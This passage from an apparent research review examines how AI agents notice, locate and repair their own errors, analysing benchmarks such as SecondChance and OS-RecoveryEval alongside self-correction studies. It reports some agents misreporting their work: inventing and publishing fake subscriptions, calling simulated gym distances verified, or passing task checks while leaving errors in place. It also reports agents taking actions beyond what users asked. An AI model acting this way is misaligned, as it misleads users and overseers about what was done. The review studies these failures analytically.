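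Other work suggests caution about both results. *ContinuityBench* (2026) interrupts runs partway through, whether or not the agent has made a mistake, and then resumes them. Average success fell from 41.7% to 28.0%, so part of the loss in Recovery-Bench may come from taking over in the middle of a task. A summary alone did better than a summary plus the full history in 11 of 18 settings. If the two were equally good, a result at least that favourable to the summary would occur about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that a full history does harm. *Handoff Debt* (2026) adds a useful measure to this kind of comparison, the extra work a new agent has to do when the handover gives it too little information.

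*Recovery-Bench*, the version of the benchmark presented at NeurIPS 2025, reports the same improvement in GPT-5's standing. Clean-start scores have risen a lot since then. *StateM* (2026) reports 95.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so the 11.2% figure is a poor guide to current agents.

In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran three newer models, all versions of GPT-5.6, on 12 of the saved failures with three recovery strategies. The strategies that looked best in one set of attempts succeeded only 1.4% to 8.3% of the time in another. These low scores are mostly evidence of trouble with the test's format. Of the 864 attempts, 487 ended because the model did not follow the required protocol, and only 364 produced a result from the task's own checker.

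Xu and colleagues also show how such low scores can create false confidence. For one model, two separate sets of attempts gave the same best strategy 85.4% of the time, but only because all three strategies had failed in both sets and tied at zero.

### SecondChance

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) avoids several of these problems. It collects 4,568 runs, including successful ones, by ten open-weight models on three benchmarks. The agent serves a simulated telecom or bank customer in τ²-bench, carries out a scripted series of requests in BFCL, and uses personal apps, such as payment apps, in AppWorld.

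A program compared each change the agents made with a reference solution and flagged 1,886 possible errors. Dokme and colleagues then sampled from these using a fixed procedure that did not depend on how any model later recovered. An AI scan picked out doubtful cases for individual review. This left 129 saved states, each taken immediately after an error and containing no other unresolved error that the program could detect.

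In one case, an agent has enabled roaming on the wrong phone line. The tool returned a success message, so the agent has no sign of the mistake.

Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues also tried to determine whether each error could be fixed. They corrected 57 of the errors using sequences of permitted actions. For another 15, the environment's code shows that no available action could fix the error. It is unknown whether the remaining 57 could be fixed.

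The standard for a fix is strict enough that some errors can't be fixed. In one BFCL task, a user asked an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist function, so it placed an order for a share. This error counts as corrected only if the order book returns to its original state, which is impossible because the trading system can cancel an order but can't delete it. Many users would still be satisfied with a cancelled order and an apology.

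Some errors leave no time for recovery. Dokme and colleagues traced 30 BFCL runs step by step to see when a fix stopped being possible. In nine runs, the erroneous action immediately made a fix impossible. In 14, a fix was still possible at the end of the run, and in seven they could not tell. In the three-state model, those nine errors would take a run directly from clean to failed, so improving r would not help.

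Twelve models continued from the saved states under four levels of help: none, a one-sentence notice that an earlier action was a mistake, the location of the mistake, or a repair plan. Ten open-weight models started from all 129 states, while GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.4-mini started from only the 75 from τ²-bench and BFCL, for 5,760 continuations in total.

Complete recovery requires the agent to correct the error, leave other protected data intact and finish the task. In τ²-bench, the agent also has to achieve what the user wanted, follow company policy, make no false claims and tell the user about the error.

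| Help | GPT-6.1 Sol: error corrected | GPT-6.1 Sol: complete recovery | All models: error corrected | All models: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Notice | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Location | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

GPT-6.1 Sol did best at every level. Only the top row measures spontaneous recovery, and the 16% in that row comes from 12 complete recoveries in 75 attempts. Even if the attempts were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 26%.

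### Successes that leave the error in place

Most benchmarks would have made the agents look better, because they check only whether the agent finished the task. In 40 of the 84 AppWorld continuations where agents passed the task's own test, the original error was still there at the end. Some still had a duplicate payment.

The gap is even wider in a smaller experiment, where GPT-5.5 made three unaided attempts at each of 18 τ²-bench states that had a known fix. It passed the task's test in 36 of the 54 attempts but never corrected the error. Its recovery rate is therefore 67% if recovery means making a mistake and still solving the task, as it does for Rahman and colleagues, but zero if the agent has to undo the mistake.

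An agent can also correct its error and still fail to meet the user's goal. With a repair plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten of the 38 τ²-bench errors but left the user's goal unmet each time. GPT-6.1 Sol corrected 16 and met the goal in 13 of those cases. Llama-3.3-70B ranks second by corrections but ties for last by complete recoveries.

Agents can also undo their own corrections. Among BFCL runs with a repair plan, 84 corrected the error at some point, but 13 of them later reversed the correction. Ten of those 13 came from open-weight models, and in these the agent had gone on to take actions the user had not asked for. Counting repairs at the first correction would give 84, compared with 72 at the end of the run.

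Which measure matters most depends on what the user needs. A user who wants a report written may care only about task success. A user whose agent paid the same bill twice cares whether the mistake was corrected and whether the correction lasted. For studying recovery, correction at the end of the run seems the best core measure, with task success reported beside it. Task success alone would give the same score to an agent that repairs its damage and one that finishes the task without repairing it.

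### Are the recovery rates really that low?

The best model's complete recovery rate of 16% seems low, given how well current agents do from a clean start. One reason is that the denominator includes errors that nobody could have fixed. The 75 states that GPT-6.1 Sol attempted include all 15 errors proven unfixable and 23 whose fixability is unknown. The following rates are recalculated from the published counts.

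| States included | Number | Complete recovery, no help | Complete recovery, repair plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75 | 16% | 27% |
| All except proven unfixable | 60 | 20% | 33% |
| Only those with a known fix | 37 | 32% | 54% |

A fair unaided rate for GPT-6.1 Sol is between 20% and 32%, depending on how many of the 23 unknown errors have a fix. The bottom row may somewhat overstate the rate, because errors with a known fix tend to be simple, involving a single field or effect. It may also slightly understate the rate, because undoing an error doesn't guarantee that the agent can still finish the task.

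Removing the difficult cases barely improves the other models' results. Even on the 37 states with a known fix, nine of the twelve models corrected no errors without a plan.

Requiring agents to tell the user about the error has little effect on the recovery rate. The requirement applies only in τ²-bench, where GPT-6.1 Sol corrected nine errors unaided and completed eight recoveries. The other eleven models corrected none there without a plan, so dropping the requirement could add at most one recovery. Across all three benchmarks, unaided models corrected 28 errors and fully recovered 22 times in 1,437 continuations. Counting every correction as a recovery would raise the overall rate only from 1.5% to 1.9%.

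A stricter rule, requiring the agent to get the user's agreement before making a correction, would have made a bigger difference. In the experiment with three attempts per state, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 20 of 54 τ²-bench recoveries without help, and only nine of those would have counted under this rule. Asking first is sensible before a bank transfer, but it seems excessive for switching off roaming that the agent had just enabled on the wrong line.

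The effect of inheriting another model's history is harder to assess. Most continuations began with such a history, and all of GPT-6.1 Sol's did, because only open-weight models supplied the errors. A strong model might easily spot a weak model's mistake, which would raise its recovery rate. It might equally accept a history that looks like its own work, or fail to follow reasoning it would not have produced, which would lower the rate. The 16% could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often GPT-6.1 Sol recovers from its own errors.

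These rates probably understate the best the models can do. GPT-6.1 Sol ran with low reasoning effort, and GPT-5.4-mini and several Qwen models ran with reasoning turned off. Extra reasoning might help a model notice a silent mistake in a long history.

Another possible explanation is that the models couldn't do the tasks. Dokme and colleagues tested this with ten open-weight models on 18 BFCL states, for 180 attempts per condition. From a clean start, the models completed 64 tasks. Starting just after the error and without help, they recovered and completed three. When the harness corrected the error and recorded the correction in the history, they completed 83. So the models would probably have failed 97 of the 177 unaided failures anyway, but the uncorrected error accounts for about 80 of them, or 45%.

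Even when the plan listed the exact calls that would fix the error, the models corrected it in only 74 of 180 attempts and completed 33 recoveries. When the harness had already corrected the error, the models undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 attempts.

The low rates for open-weight models therefore seem real for this kind of error in short runs. The τ²-bench runs stop after 200 steps, so they couldn't include a detour as long as Gemini's, which lasted 836 messages. The program that selected the errors flagged only those that changed the environment's state. A similar program would have missed Gemini's false belief that its business had failed, because that belief changed nothing in the simulation.

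## Finding whether agents fail to notice, locate or repair an error

To recover, an agent that has switched on roaming for the wrong phone line has to notice that something is wrong, locate the mistake among its earlier steps, and repair it by switching roaming off for that line. Failing at any stage leaves the error in place, so a developer can't tell from a recovery rate what to fix. An agent that overlooks its errors might benefit from checking its work more often, while one that finds them but can't undo them might need better tools.

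### How graded hints separate the stages

Researchers can restart an agent from the same saved error several times and give it more help each time. With no hint, the agent has to get through all three stages. If a message warns it that an earlier step was wrong, it only has to locate and repair the error. If the message also says which step, only the repair is left. Let "notice", "locate" and "repair" stand for the chance of getting through each stage once the earlier ones are complete. Then

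recovery with no hint = notice × locate × repair

recovery after a warning = locate × repair

recovery when told the location = repair

Suppose an agent recovers from 12% of errors with no hint, 30% when warned that there is an error, and 40% when told where it is. Its chance of noticing an error is 12/30, or 40%. Its chance of locating an error it knows about is 30/40, or 75%, and its chance of repairing one it has located is 40%.

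This calculation assumes that a hint completes a stage and does nothing else. But a warning may also make the agent suspicious of correct work, and naming a step may simply prompt it to try again. Two controls would measure these effects. Giving a false warning in a run without errors would show how often the agent breaks something in response, and naming a random step would show how much of the benefit comes from another attempt. OS-RecoveryEval and SecondChance, the two agent benchmarks with graded hints, report neither control, but research on how models correct their own answers has results relevant to both.

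### Self-correction without an environment

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, with no outside feedback. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when the correct answers were used this way, but fell to 74.7% when they were not. Stopping when the answer is correct means that the model doesn't have to notice its own errors and can't change an answer that is already right.

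Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, measured how Gemini 1.5 Flash's answers to harder mathematics problems changed when it revised them. The model changed 4.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong, so accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. It corrected about 10% of its wrong answers and spoiled 30% of its right ones. A test that contained only wrong answers would have shown the corrections but not the new errors.

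*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested locating and correcting errors separately. GPT-4, the best of five models at finding the first mistake in a piece of written reasoning, was right 52.9% of the time. For the correction test, a program cut PaLM 2's reasoning just before the known mistake, had the model write a different step and let it continue. This turned 18% to 44% of wrong answers into right ones, depending on the task. Cutting at a random step corrected 5% to 22%, and in four of the five tasks it gave roughly half the benefit of cutting at the mistake.

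Models seem to find it hard to locate mistakes even with plenty of help. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) tested whether models could find the error in a student's solution when they also had the correct solution, and according to its full title, they cannot.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026), a small study of older models, found that GPT-3.5 identified 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong and corrected 27%, while Claude 3 Haiku identified only 10% but corrected 29%. Li concludes that detection doesn't predict correction, but both measures are easy to misread. The detection test used only wrong solutions, so a model that labelled every solution wrong would have scored 100%. The correction prompt told the model to check each step, which could lead it to solve the problem afresh without noticing any error. Location hints lowered both models' correction rates, but the models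 had generated those hints themselves, and many were probably wrong.

Training can improve self-correction. Kumar and colleagues first tried fine-tuning models on examples of successful revision, but this raised accuracy by at most 1.8 percentage points between the first and second answers. The models mostly learned not to change their answers. In one test, the trained model got better at correcting a fixed set of mistakes but worse at correcting its own new ones. Their reinforcement-learning method, SCoRe, therefore has the model practise on its own current mistakes. It first trains the model to improve its second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written. It then rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement between them. On the harder mathematics problems, the second answer went from 11.2 points worse than the first to 4.4 points better.

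Newer reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer, often correct themselves along the way. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the reasoning and let the models continue. Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected 42.7% of the errors in school mathematics and 81.9% in a harder set. Models from DeepSeek's R1 family did so in less than 6% of the school problems, but in 55% to 78% of those problems they left the error uncorrected and still gave the right final answer. The 2023 conclusion therefore no longer holds for such models on this kind of problem, although planted errors may be easier to overcome than a model's own.

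*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that asking a reasoning model for one more review measures extra revision after the model has already deliberated, and does not isolate the effect of reasoning training. If the extra review changes little, the model may already have made the corrections it could.

### Why repairing an environment is different

A model corrects an answer by writing a better one, and the old answer has no further effect. It can even leave an error in its reasoning, as the R1 models did, provided the final answer is right. But an agent that has paid a bill twice can't fix that by reasoning correctly afterwards. It has to find an action that reverses the second payment, if there is one, and then correct whatever it has since done on the assumption that it paid only once. By then, the step that caused the error may have dropped out of its context.

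An agent also has the advantage of being able to check its environment for evidence. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) let models check their answers with a search engine or by running code. ChatGPT's score on three sets of factual questions rose by an average of 7.7 points with search, and by about 2.3 when the same procedure ran without it. Running code made less difference in school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with code and to 77.0% without it. Outside evidence seems to help most when the model lacks a fact, as agents often do. The vending agent, for example, could not have worked out the delivery's arrival time by reasoning alone.

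The self-correction results therefore don't measure how often agents recover. They are mainly useful here as a warning about method, because they show that a model's attempts to fix errors can do harm that a test made up only of errors won't detect.

### OS-RecoveryEval

OS-RecoveryEval, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, uses graded hints with agents that work on a desktop computer. In one task, the agent has to list a user's recurring charges, write a memo about the most expensive ones and post an update on a professional network. At step 14, a Qwen3.5-35B-A3B agent left the banking application without opening any of the seven automatic payments listed there. It then invented four subscriptions, saved them in the memo and published them at step 64. To recover, the agent had to return to the banking application, read the real payments and correct both the memo and the post.

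To build the benchmark, Hu and colleagues had six agents attempt 184 tasks three times each. When an agent failed all three attempts at a task, the researchers kept the one with the highest partial score, which gave 619 failures. Ten graduate researchers marked the root cause of each failure, defined as the earliest action that the agent did not undo and without which the task would have remained solvable. They also repaired unrelated earlier mistakes. Each agent then resumed its own failed attempts from up to six points, between 0 and 25 steps after the root cause, for a total of 2,250 saved states.

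Each agent attempted every state three times: once with no hint, once with a warning and once with a location hint, which gave the step, the application and the type of error. An agent recovered if it passed every item in the task's marking scheme. The table's recovery rates after hints are calculated from the published gains.

| Agent | States | Noticed, no hint | Recovered, no hint | Recovered, warning | Recovered, location |
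|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 69 | 37.7% | 21.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 33.1% | 23.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 30.9% | 12.0% | 18.3% | 31.4% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 28.1% | 4.6% | 6.4% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 571 | 19.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 683 | 20.2% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

These recovery rates are far below the 54.8% in ReInBench's desktop runs, probably mainly because the errors were chosen differently. ReInBench counts every error in a run, including typing mistakes that the agent fixes at the next step. A root cause in OS-RecoveryEval is, by definition, an error that the agent had already failed to recover from once.

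It is more surprising that the agents recovered at all. GPT 5.5 had failed 27 tasks three times out of three, yet it completed seven of them without a hint when it resumed immediately after the root cause. Luck is unlikely to explain this, because GPT 5.5 had been failing these tasks consistently. Its clean-start success rate of 85.0% implies about 83 failures in 552 attempts, and these 27 tasks account for 81 of them. More likely, it recovered because the annotators had repaired its earlier mistakes and the message at takeover told it to inspect the record of the run so far. The no-hint condition therefore seems to have given the agents some help.

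### Which stage fails most?

Hu and colleagues found that, across all agents, 102 recoveries occurred without a hint. Warning agents that there was an error added 43 recoveries, while telling them where it was added 124. Because the warning added only about a third as many recoveries as the location, they conclude that locating the error is the main obstacle to diagnosis. They add that repair remains a severe barrier.

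Under the formulas for the three stages, agents are most likely to fail at repair. The three strongest agents together had a recovery rate of 18.0% with no hint, 24.3% after a warning and 36.8% when given the error's location. These rates imply a 74% chance of noticing the error (18.0/24.3), a 66% chance of locating it once noticed (24.3/36.8) and a 37% chance of repairing it once located. Most of the loss therefore remains even when the agent is told where the error is.

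But the 74% is better read as the share of errors that these agents would have recovered from without a warning, out of those they can recover from with one. It can't be the share of errors they notice, because a judge model that read their reasoning found signs of recognition in only about 33% of the same takeovers. Part of the gap may come from agents that fixed an error without mentioning it. Most of it probably arises because the stages are not independent. An agent tends to notice the errors that it can also repair, and a warning about any other error leads to no recovery.

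The numbers are also fairly uncertain. The three strongest agents recovered 24 more times with the warning, with a margin of error of about 22 if the attempts are independent. Human judges and the judge model each passed 29 of 245 sampled takeovers, but they agreed on only 22 of those passes. The overall rate may still be about right, but many individual recoveries are in doubt.

The effect of each hint depended on the type of error, which the averages don't show. At depth 0, 33 of the 48 recoveries without a hint were from slips in execution, such as a click in the wrong place, and neither hint increased that number. The warning added 15 recoveries, 13 of them from errors of perception, such as a misread page. Giving the location added another 23, 19 of them from planning errors. No agent recovered from a planning error without a hint. A misplaced click usually changes the screen in an unexpected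 way, while the screen looks normal after a decision to skip the automatic payments.

The agents' movements between applications show more directly whether they locate and repair an error. In 1,539 states, the error path crossed at least two applications. With no hint, the agents went back to the application where the error began in 33% of takeovers. Warning them of an error raised this to 39%, and telling them its location raised it to 93%. Yet under each condition, only about one in ten of the runs that went back recovered, so returning to the right application was usually not enough.

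The agents may still have been able to undo the error. Most of the states came from three weaker agents that completed only 5% to 18% of tasks from a clean start, so many takeovers would have failed even with the error gone. Measuring repair separately from the rest of the task requires a fourth condition, in which the harness corrects the error before the agent continues. Dokme and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment with SecondChance.

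### Does recovery collapse with depth?

Recovery without a hint fell steadily as the agents took over later.

| Steps after root cause | States | Recoveries | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 619 | 48 | 7.8% |
| 5 | 483 | 24 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 401 | 16 | 4.0% |
| 15 | 320 | 9 | 2.8% |
| 20 | 247 | 5 | 2.0% |
| 25 | 180 | 0 | 0% |

The agents kept only their 20 most recent screenshots, so by depth 25 the screenshot showing the root cause was no longer in the context. Hu and colleagues consider this a key reason for the drop to zero.

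The errors also change from row to row. A failure is included at depth 25 only if the run continued for at least that long and the error had not yet become explicit. The last row therefore leaves out 439 of the 619 failures and keeps errors that stayed hidden for a long time. If half of all errors became explicit within 25 steps, and agents recovered from 20% of those and 2% of the rest at any depth, the overall recovery rate would fall from 11% at depth 0 to 2% at depth 25, even though no single error had become harder to fix.

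It is unclear how much of the real decline has this cause. Execution slips account for most recoveries without a hint. They make up 19.1% of the failures and about 18.0% of the states from depth 5 onwards, so the mix of error types hardly changes. Within each type, however, the errors that stay hidden may be the harder ones. The mix of agents does change, as the three strongest supply 22% of the states at depth 0 and 11% at depth 25.

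Hu and colleagues report that the final drop also holds for the 180 failures with states at both depth 20 and depth 25. This is a fairer comparison, but agents made only five recoveries at depth 20, so it compares at most five recoveries with none. If depth made no difference, all five would occur at depth 20 one time in 32. The three strongest agents have 19 states at depth 25, and no recoveries in 19 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 15%. Recovery probably gets harder with depth, but the evidence for a sudden collapse when the screenshot disappears is weak. Reporting how often agents recovered at depth 0 from those same 180 failures would show how much of the decline comes from selection.

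### Training on recoveries

Hu and colleagues also built a training set, OS-RecoveryTrain. They linked tasks from OSWorld into longer workflows, so that agents had to get a value from another application instead of from the user. Agents attempted these workflows, and a program traced each failure to its root cause by comparing it with a correct run. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B then tried to recover with increasingly detailed hints. It had up to 24 attempts at each state, followed by a single attempt by a stronger model. Hu and colleagues kept the first continuation that passed the final check and removed the hints from it, leaving 8,577 examples in which an agent seems to find and fix the error by itself.

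After fine-tuning on recovery examples, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B recovered without a hint from 10.3% of its own saved failures, up from 0.4%, and noticed 31.9% of them, up from 19.8%. Its success rate on the benchmark's tasks from a clean start rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. A version trained on the same amount of successful work without errors also improved from a clean start, to 13.8%, but its recovery rate stayed at 0.4%. This is good evidence that the model learned something from the recovery examples that ordinary demonstrations did not provide. The model trained on recovery examples still recovered from none of the failures at depths 20 and 25.

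The smaller model also recovered from 14.9% of Kimi-K3's failures, while Kimi-K3 itself recovered from 12.0%. With one attempt at each of 175 states, that is about 26 recoveries against 21, a difference too small to show that the smaller model is better at recovering from these failures.

Another variant shows a weakness in the benchmark. Hu and colleagues trained it on workflows without the checks that tied each task to a correct run. Its recovery rate was 13.0%, higher than the full version's, but it noticed fewer errors and completed only 17.2% of tasks from a clean start. They attribute this to the agent resetting earlier work indiscriminately. Every saved state in OS-RecoveryEval contains an error, so an agent that always assumes something is wrong can do well there and still damage sound work elsewhere, much as Gemini 1.5 Flash spoiled its right answers. Adding some states without errors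 would reveal this problem.

### Evidence that agents did not use

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents that answered questions or wrote programs. They checked whether the agents already had the evidence they needed, rather than needing hints from outside. In 68 of the runs (72%), something in the record before the failure contradicted the error. In 32 of those 68, the evidence was there when the error began.

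In 88% of the 68 runs, no agent acted on the evidence. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one of these, an agent checking the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs. There was some response in 34 of the 95, most often a retry or a new plan, but no response removed all of the wrong state, and only four removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agents ended up in a similar loop.

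The finding that no response fully removed the recorded error is much weaker than it looks, because the definition of that error nearly guarantees it. All 95 runs had failed, and for each one the annotator recorded the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure. If a response had fully removed that error, its consequences would not have reached the end, so the annotator would have recorded a different error or the run would have succeeded and been left out of the sample.

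The 72% figure has a similar problem. Successful runs may contain just as much unused evidence against errors that turned out to be harmless, and without data on those runs we can't tell whether ignoring evidence makes failure more likely. Claude did all the annotation, with one instance per run, and Wang and colleagues report no check of its agreement with human annotators. Hindsight may also have led it to mark some ambiguous observations as contradictions.

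Some agents were also stopped before they could respond to the evidence. In about 16 of the 29 sampled runs by one system, Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the harness then produced the final answer itself. It is unknown how those agents would have responded.

The study shows that missing information does not explain every failure to notice an error. In at least 60 runs, the agents left the error in place even though the evidence was available, so giving them more to read might not have helped.

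### Returning to an earlier desktop state

*Lost in Recovery* isolates the repair stage differently, by showing the agent the state it should restore. Bang and colleagues selected successful runs that also worked three times in a row when replayed. They stopped each run partway and had the same model deliberately go off course, usually for one step in the short version and up to five in the long one. They then let the agent continue, either with its ordinary instructions or with a picture of the earlier state and an instruction to return to it.

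The explicit instruction raised success by an average of 17.9 percentage points in the short version. Since the agent no longer had to notice or locate the error, the gain shows that agents can often undo a small detour that they would otherwise leave alone. Some agents find repair difficult even with the instruction. EvoCUA-32B undid 0% to 4% of the short detours on OSWorld across several settings, though it undid 14% to 20% on a Windows benchmark.

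The results without the instruction are a poor measure of spontaneous recovery. Claude Sonnet 4.6 restored the earlier state in 27.0% of cases when it had at most two steps, but in only 6.4% when it had ten. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 17.9% to 5.2%. Having more steps doesn't make an agent less able to undo a mistake, so it's likelier that the agents corrected their course and continued the task. An agent that does this fails the test, which requires a return to the earlier state.

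Some of the detours may not have been errors. Bang and colleagues kept a detour if the task's checker reported failure afterwards, but an unfinished task fails that check anyway. An agent that only opened a harmless menu has no reason to restore the exact screen it had before.

Bang and colleagues also added their recovery procedure to complete runs, using a separate model to detect errors. The success rate rose slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 70.3% to 71.8%, and fell for EvoCUA-32B, from 54.9% to 51.6%. They conclude that weak recovery can make a run worse. That is plausible, but each figure averages only two runs, and EvoCUA-32B's baseline alone varied by more than the drop.

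### Why a location helps in one benchmark and not in another

Telling agents the location of the error more than doubled recovery in OS-RecoveryEval. In SecondChance, it made almost no difference to most models, but a repair plan helped considerably.

Part of the contrast comes from the models. The benefit in OS-RecoveryEval was mostly confined to the three strongest agents, which rose from 18.0% to 36.8%, while the other three rose from 1.8% to 4.6%. The strongest model in SecondChance, GPT-6.1 Sol, also gained a little from being given the location. Weak agents gained little in either benchmark, probably because they couldn't carry out the repair.

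The distance to the error can't be the whole explanation. SecondChance agents take over immediately after the mistake, so they have little to search through once they know it exists. But the location also helped the strongest agents at depth 0 in OS-RecoveryEval, where they recovered 23% of the time with no hint, 30% after a warning and 42% with the location. That last hint also named the type of error, such as invented data or the wrong scope. For a planning mistake that left no trace on the screen, knowing the type may have helped the agent more than knowing the step number.

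The biggest difference is probably in what a repair involves. Every error in SecondChance has already changed something, such as a phone line or an order, so an agent that knows which action was wrong must still work out how to reverse it, which is the information the repair plan provides. Many errors in OS-RecoveryEval have changed nothing yet at depth 0. The agent that skipped the automatic payments could have recovered at that point by going back and reading them, which is ordinary work once it knows what it missed.

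Researchers could test this explanation by running the same models on both benchmarks, with a repair plan added to OS-RecoveryEval and the type of error added to SecondChance's location hint. If the explanation is right, the location should help most with errors that have not yet changed the environment, and the repair plan should help most with errors that have already changed it.

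## Testing what predicts recovery and what predicts further errors

Agents that make many errors usually finish fewer tasks, but the errors may not be the reason, because a hard task can cause both the errors and the failure to recover from them. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. It makes an early error in 20 of the easy tasks and 80 of the hard ones, and it completes 90% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones whether or not it made that error. It then completes 76 of the 100 tasks without an early error and only 34 of the 100 with one, even though the errors had no effect on completion.

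Published comparisons of error counts and success rates don't separate the effect of errors from the effect of task difficulty. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), which introduced the Toolathlon benchmark of long tasks in everyday and professional software, reports that most models succeeded less often when they made more tool-call errors, and takes this as a sign that misunderstanding a tool hurts performance. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. It completed 40.1% of tasks when none of its actions failed, but only 6.7% when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the history. They point out that agents make more errors on harder tasks and also complete fewer of them, so the gap alone can't show what effect the errors have.

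Researchers can control for difficulty in three ways. They can edit the history so that a model faces the same step after more or fewer mistakes. This gives the strongest evidence about the effect of a history, though the edited text may look unlike anything the agent would write. They can also run one model on the same task several times and compare the good runs with the bad ones. The model writes these histories itself, but one run may reach a harder part of the task than another. Finally, they can restart several agents from one saved error state, which makes the comparison between agents fair but doesn't show how often each agent would get into that state.

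### Mistakes in the history

Sinha and colleagues edited histories in their running-sum task. If k(t) is the word at turn *t* and D[k(t)] its value in the dictionary, a whole number from −99 to 99, the new total should be

S(t) = S(t−1) + D[k(t)]

Accuracy per turn falls as the task goes on. This may be because the input gets longer, or because the model's earlier mistakes make further mistakes more likely. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

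A turn counts as correct if the update is right, even when the total it starts from is wrong, so a mistake in the history doesn't automatically make later turns incorrect. For example, if the total should be 40 but the history shows 43, and the next word is worth 7, then 50 is a correct answer.

Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The number of turns was the same each time, so the wrong answers caused the extra fall, an effect called self-conditioning.

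Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so increasing model size largely prevents the loss of accuracy that comes from length alone. Their accuracy still dropped as the history filled with errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation will follow a history full of mistakes with another mistake, and that larger models are better at finding the most likely continuation.

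The exception was Qwen3 with thinking turned on, which makes the model reason at length before each answer. Its accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught thinking models to aim for the right answer instead of a likely one. Another possible cause is that the reasoning from earlier turns is dropped from the input, so the model treats each turn separately. The models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. Ordinary models prompted to reason step by step still got worse, and asking models to check their answers solved only part of the problem.

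A model can safely ignore its old answers in this task because the dictionary and all the words are still in its context, but an agent can't safely ignore an earlier mistake that has changed its environment.

The experiment also measures only the risk of another error, q in the three-state model, and not the chance of recovery, r. A model that makes no further errors may still never recover. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, process a long list of records and number each one. Without interference, the model made no numbering error in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of the model's own past lines so that its number was 10 too high. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number, and its count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. Every step after the change was a correct update, so Sinha and colleagues' measure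 would count no further mistakes, even though the model hadn't recovered.

The model had the information it needed in its context, since the earlier lines had the right numbers and the sequence jumped. When Serval put the true count in front of every later message, the model returned to that count within two steps in all 20 runs. The model recovered with help, but this shows that it could write the right number once something drew attention to it.

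### Tests with newer models and working agents

Planted mistakes also influence commercial models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares how often models solved each of a set of spatial puzzles with and without two of their own wrong answers in the conversation. The rank correlation between the two solve rates was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A low correlation means the mistakes can make a model fail puzzles it otherwise nearly always solves, which describes GPT-4.1 much better than Gemini. The correlations don't show how much accuracy the models lost, because a model that lost 30 percentage points on every puzzle would still have a correlation of 1.

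In none of these tests can an error change the environment. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) criticizes earlier work on self-conditioning for this, and varies the agent's history and the environment separately. It finds that removing an error from the history hurts when the error remains in the environment, so trimming a history may not always be safe.

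Wang, An and colleagues ran the edited-history test on a working agent. They stopped unfinished ALFWorld runs a quarter or half of the way through and added one to three failed actions that left the simulated house unchanged, along with their error messages. For comparison, they added neutral turns of the same length to the same runs. The agent then continued with the same number of actions left. The table shows the change in its success rate, in percentage points.

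| Turns added | When | Failed actions | Neutral text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A quarter through | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.8 |
| 1 | Halfway | −4.3 | −2.3 | −2.0 |
| 2 | A quarter through | −5.7 | −3.8 | −1.9 |
| 2 | Halfway | −6.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | A quarter through | −8.2 | −5.6 | −2.6 |
| 3 | Halfway | −8.8 | −5.9 | −2.9 |

The last column shows the effect of the errors themselves, which is small and doesn't grow with the number of failures. Strong self-conditioning would make it grow, although differences of a point or two may be noise. Three failed actions hurt more than one mainly because they take up more of the context.

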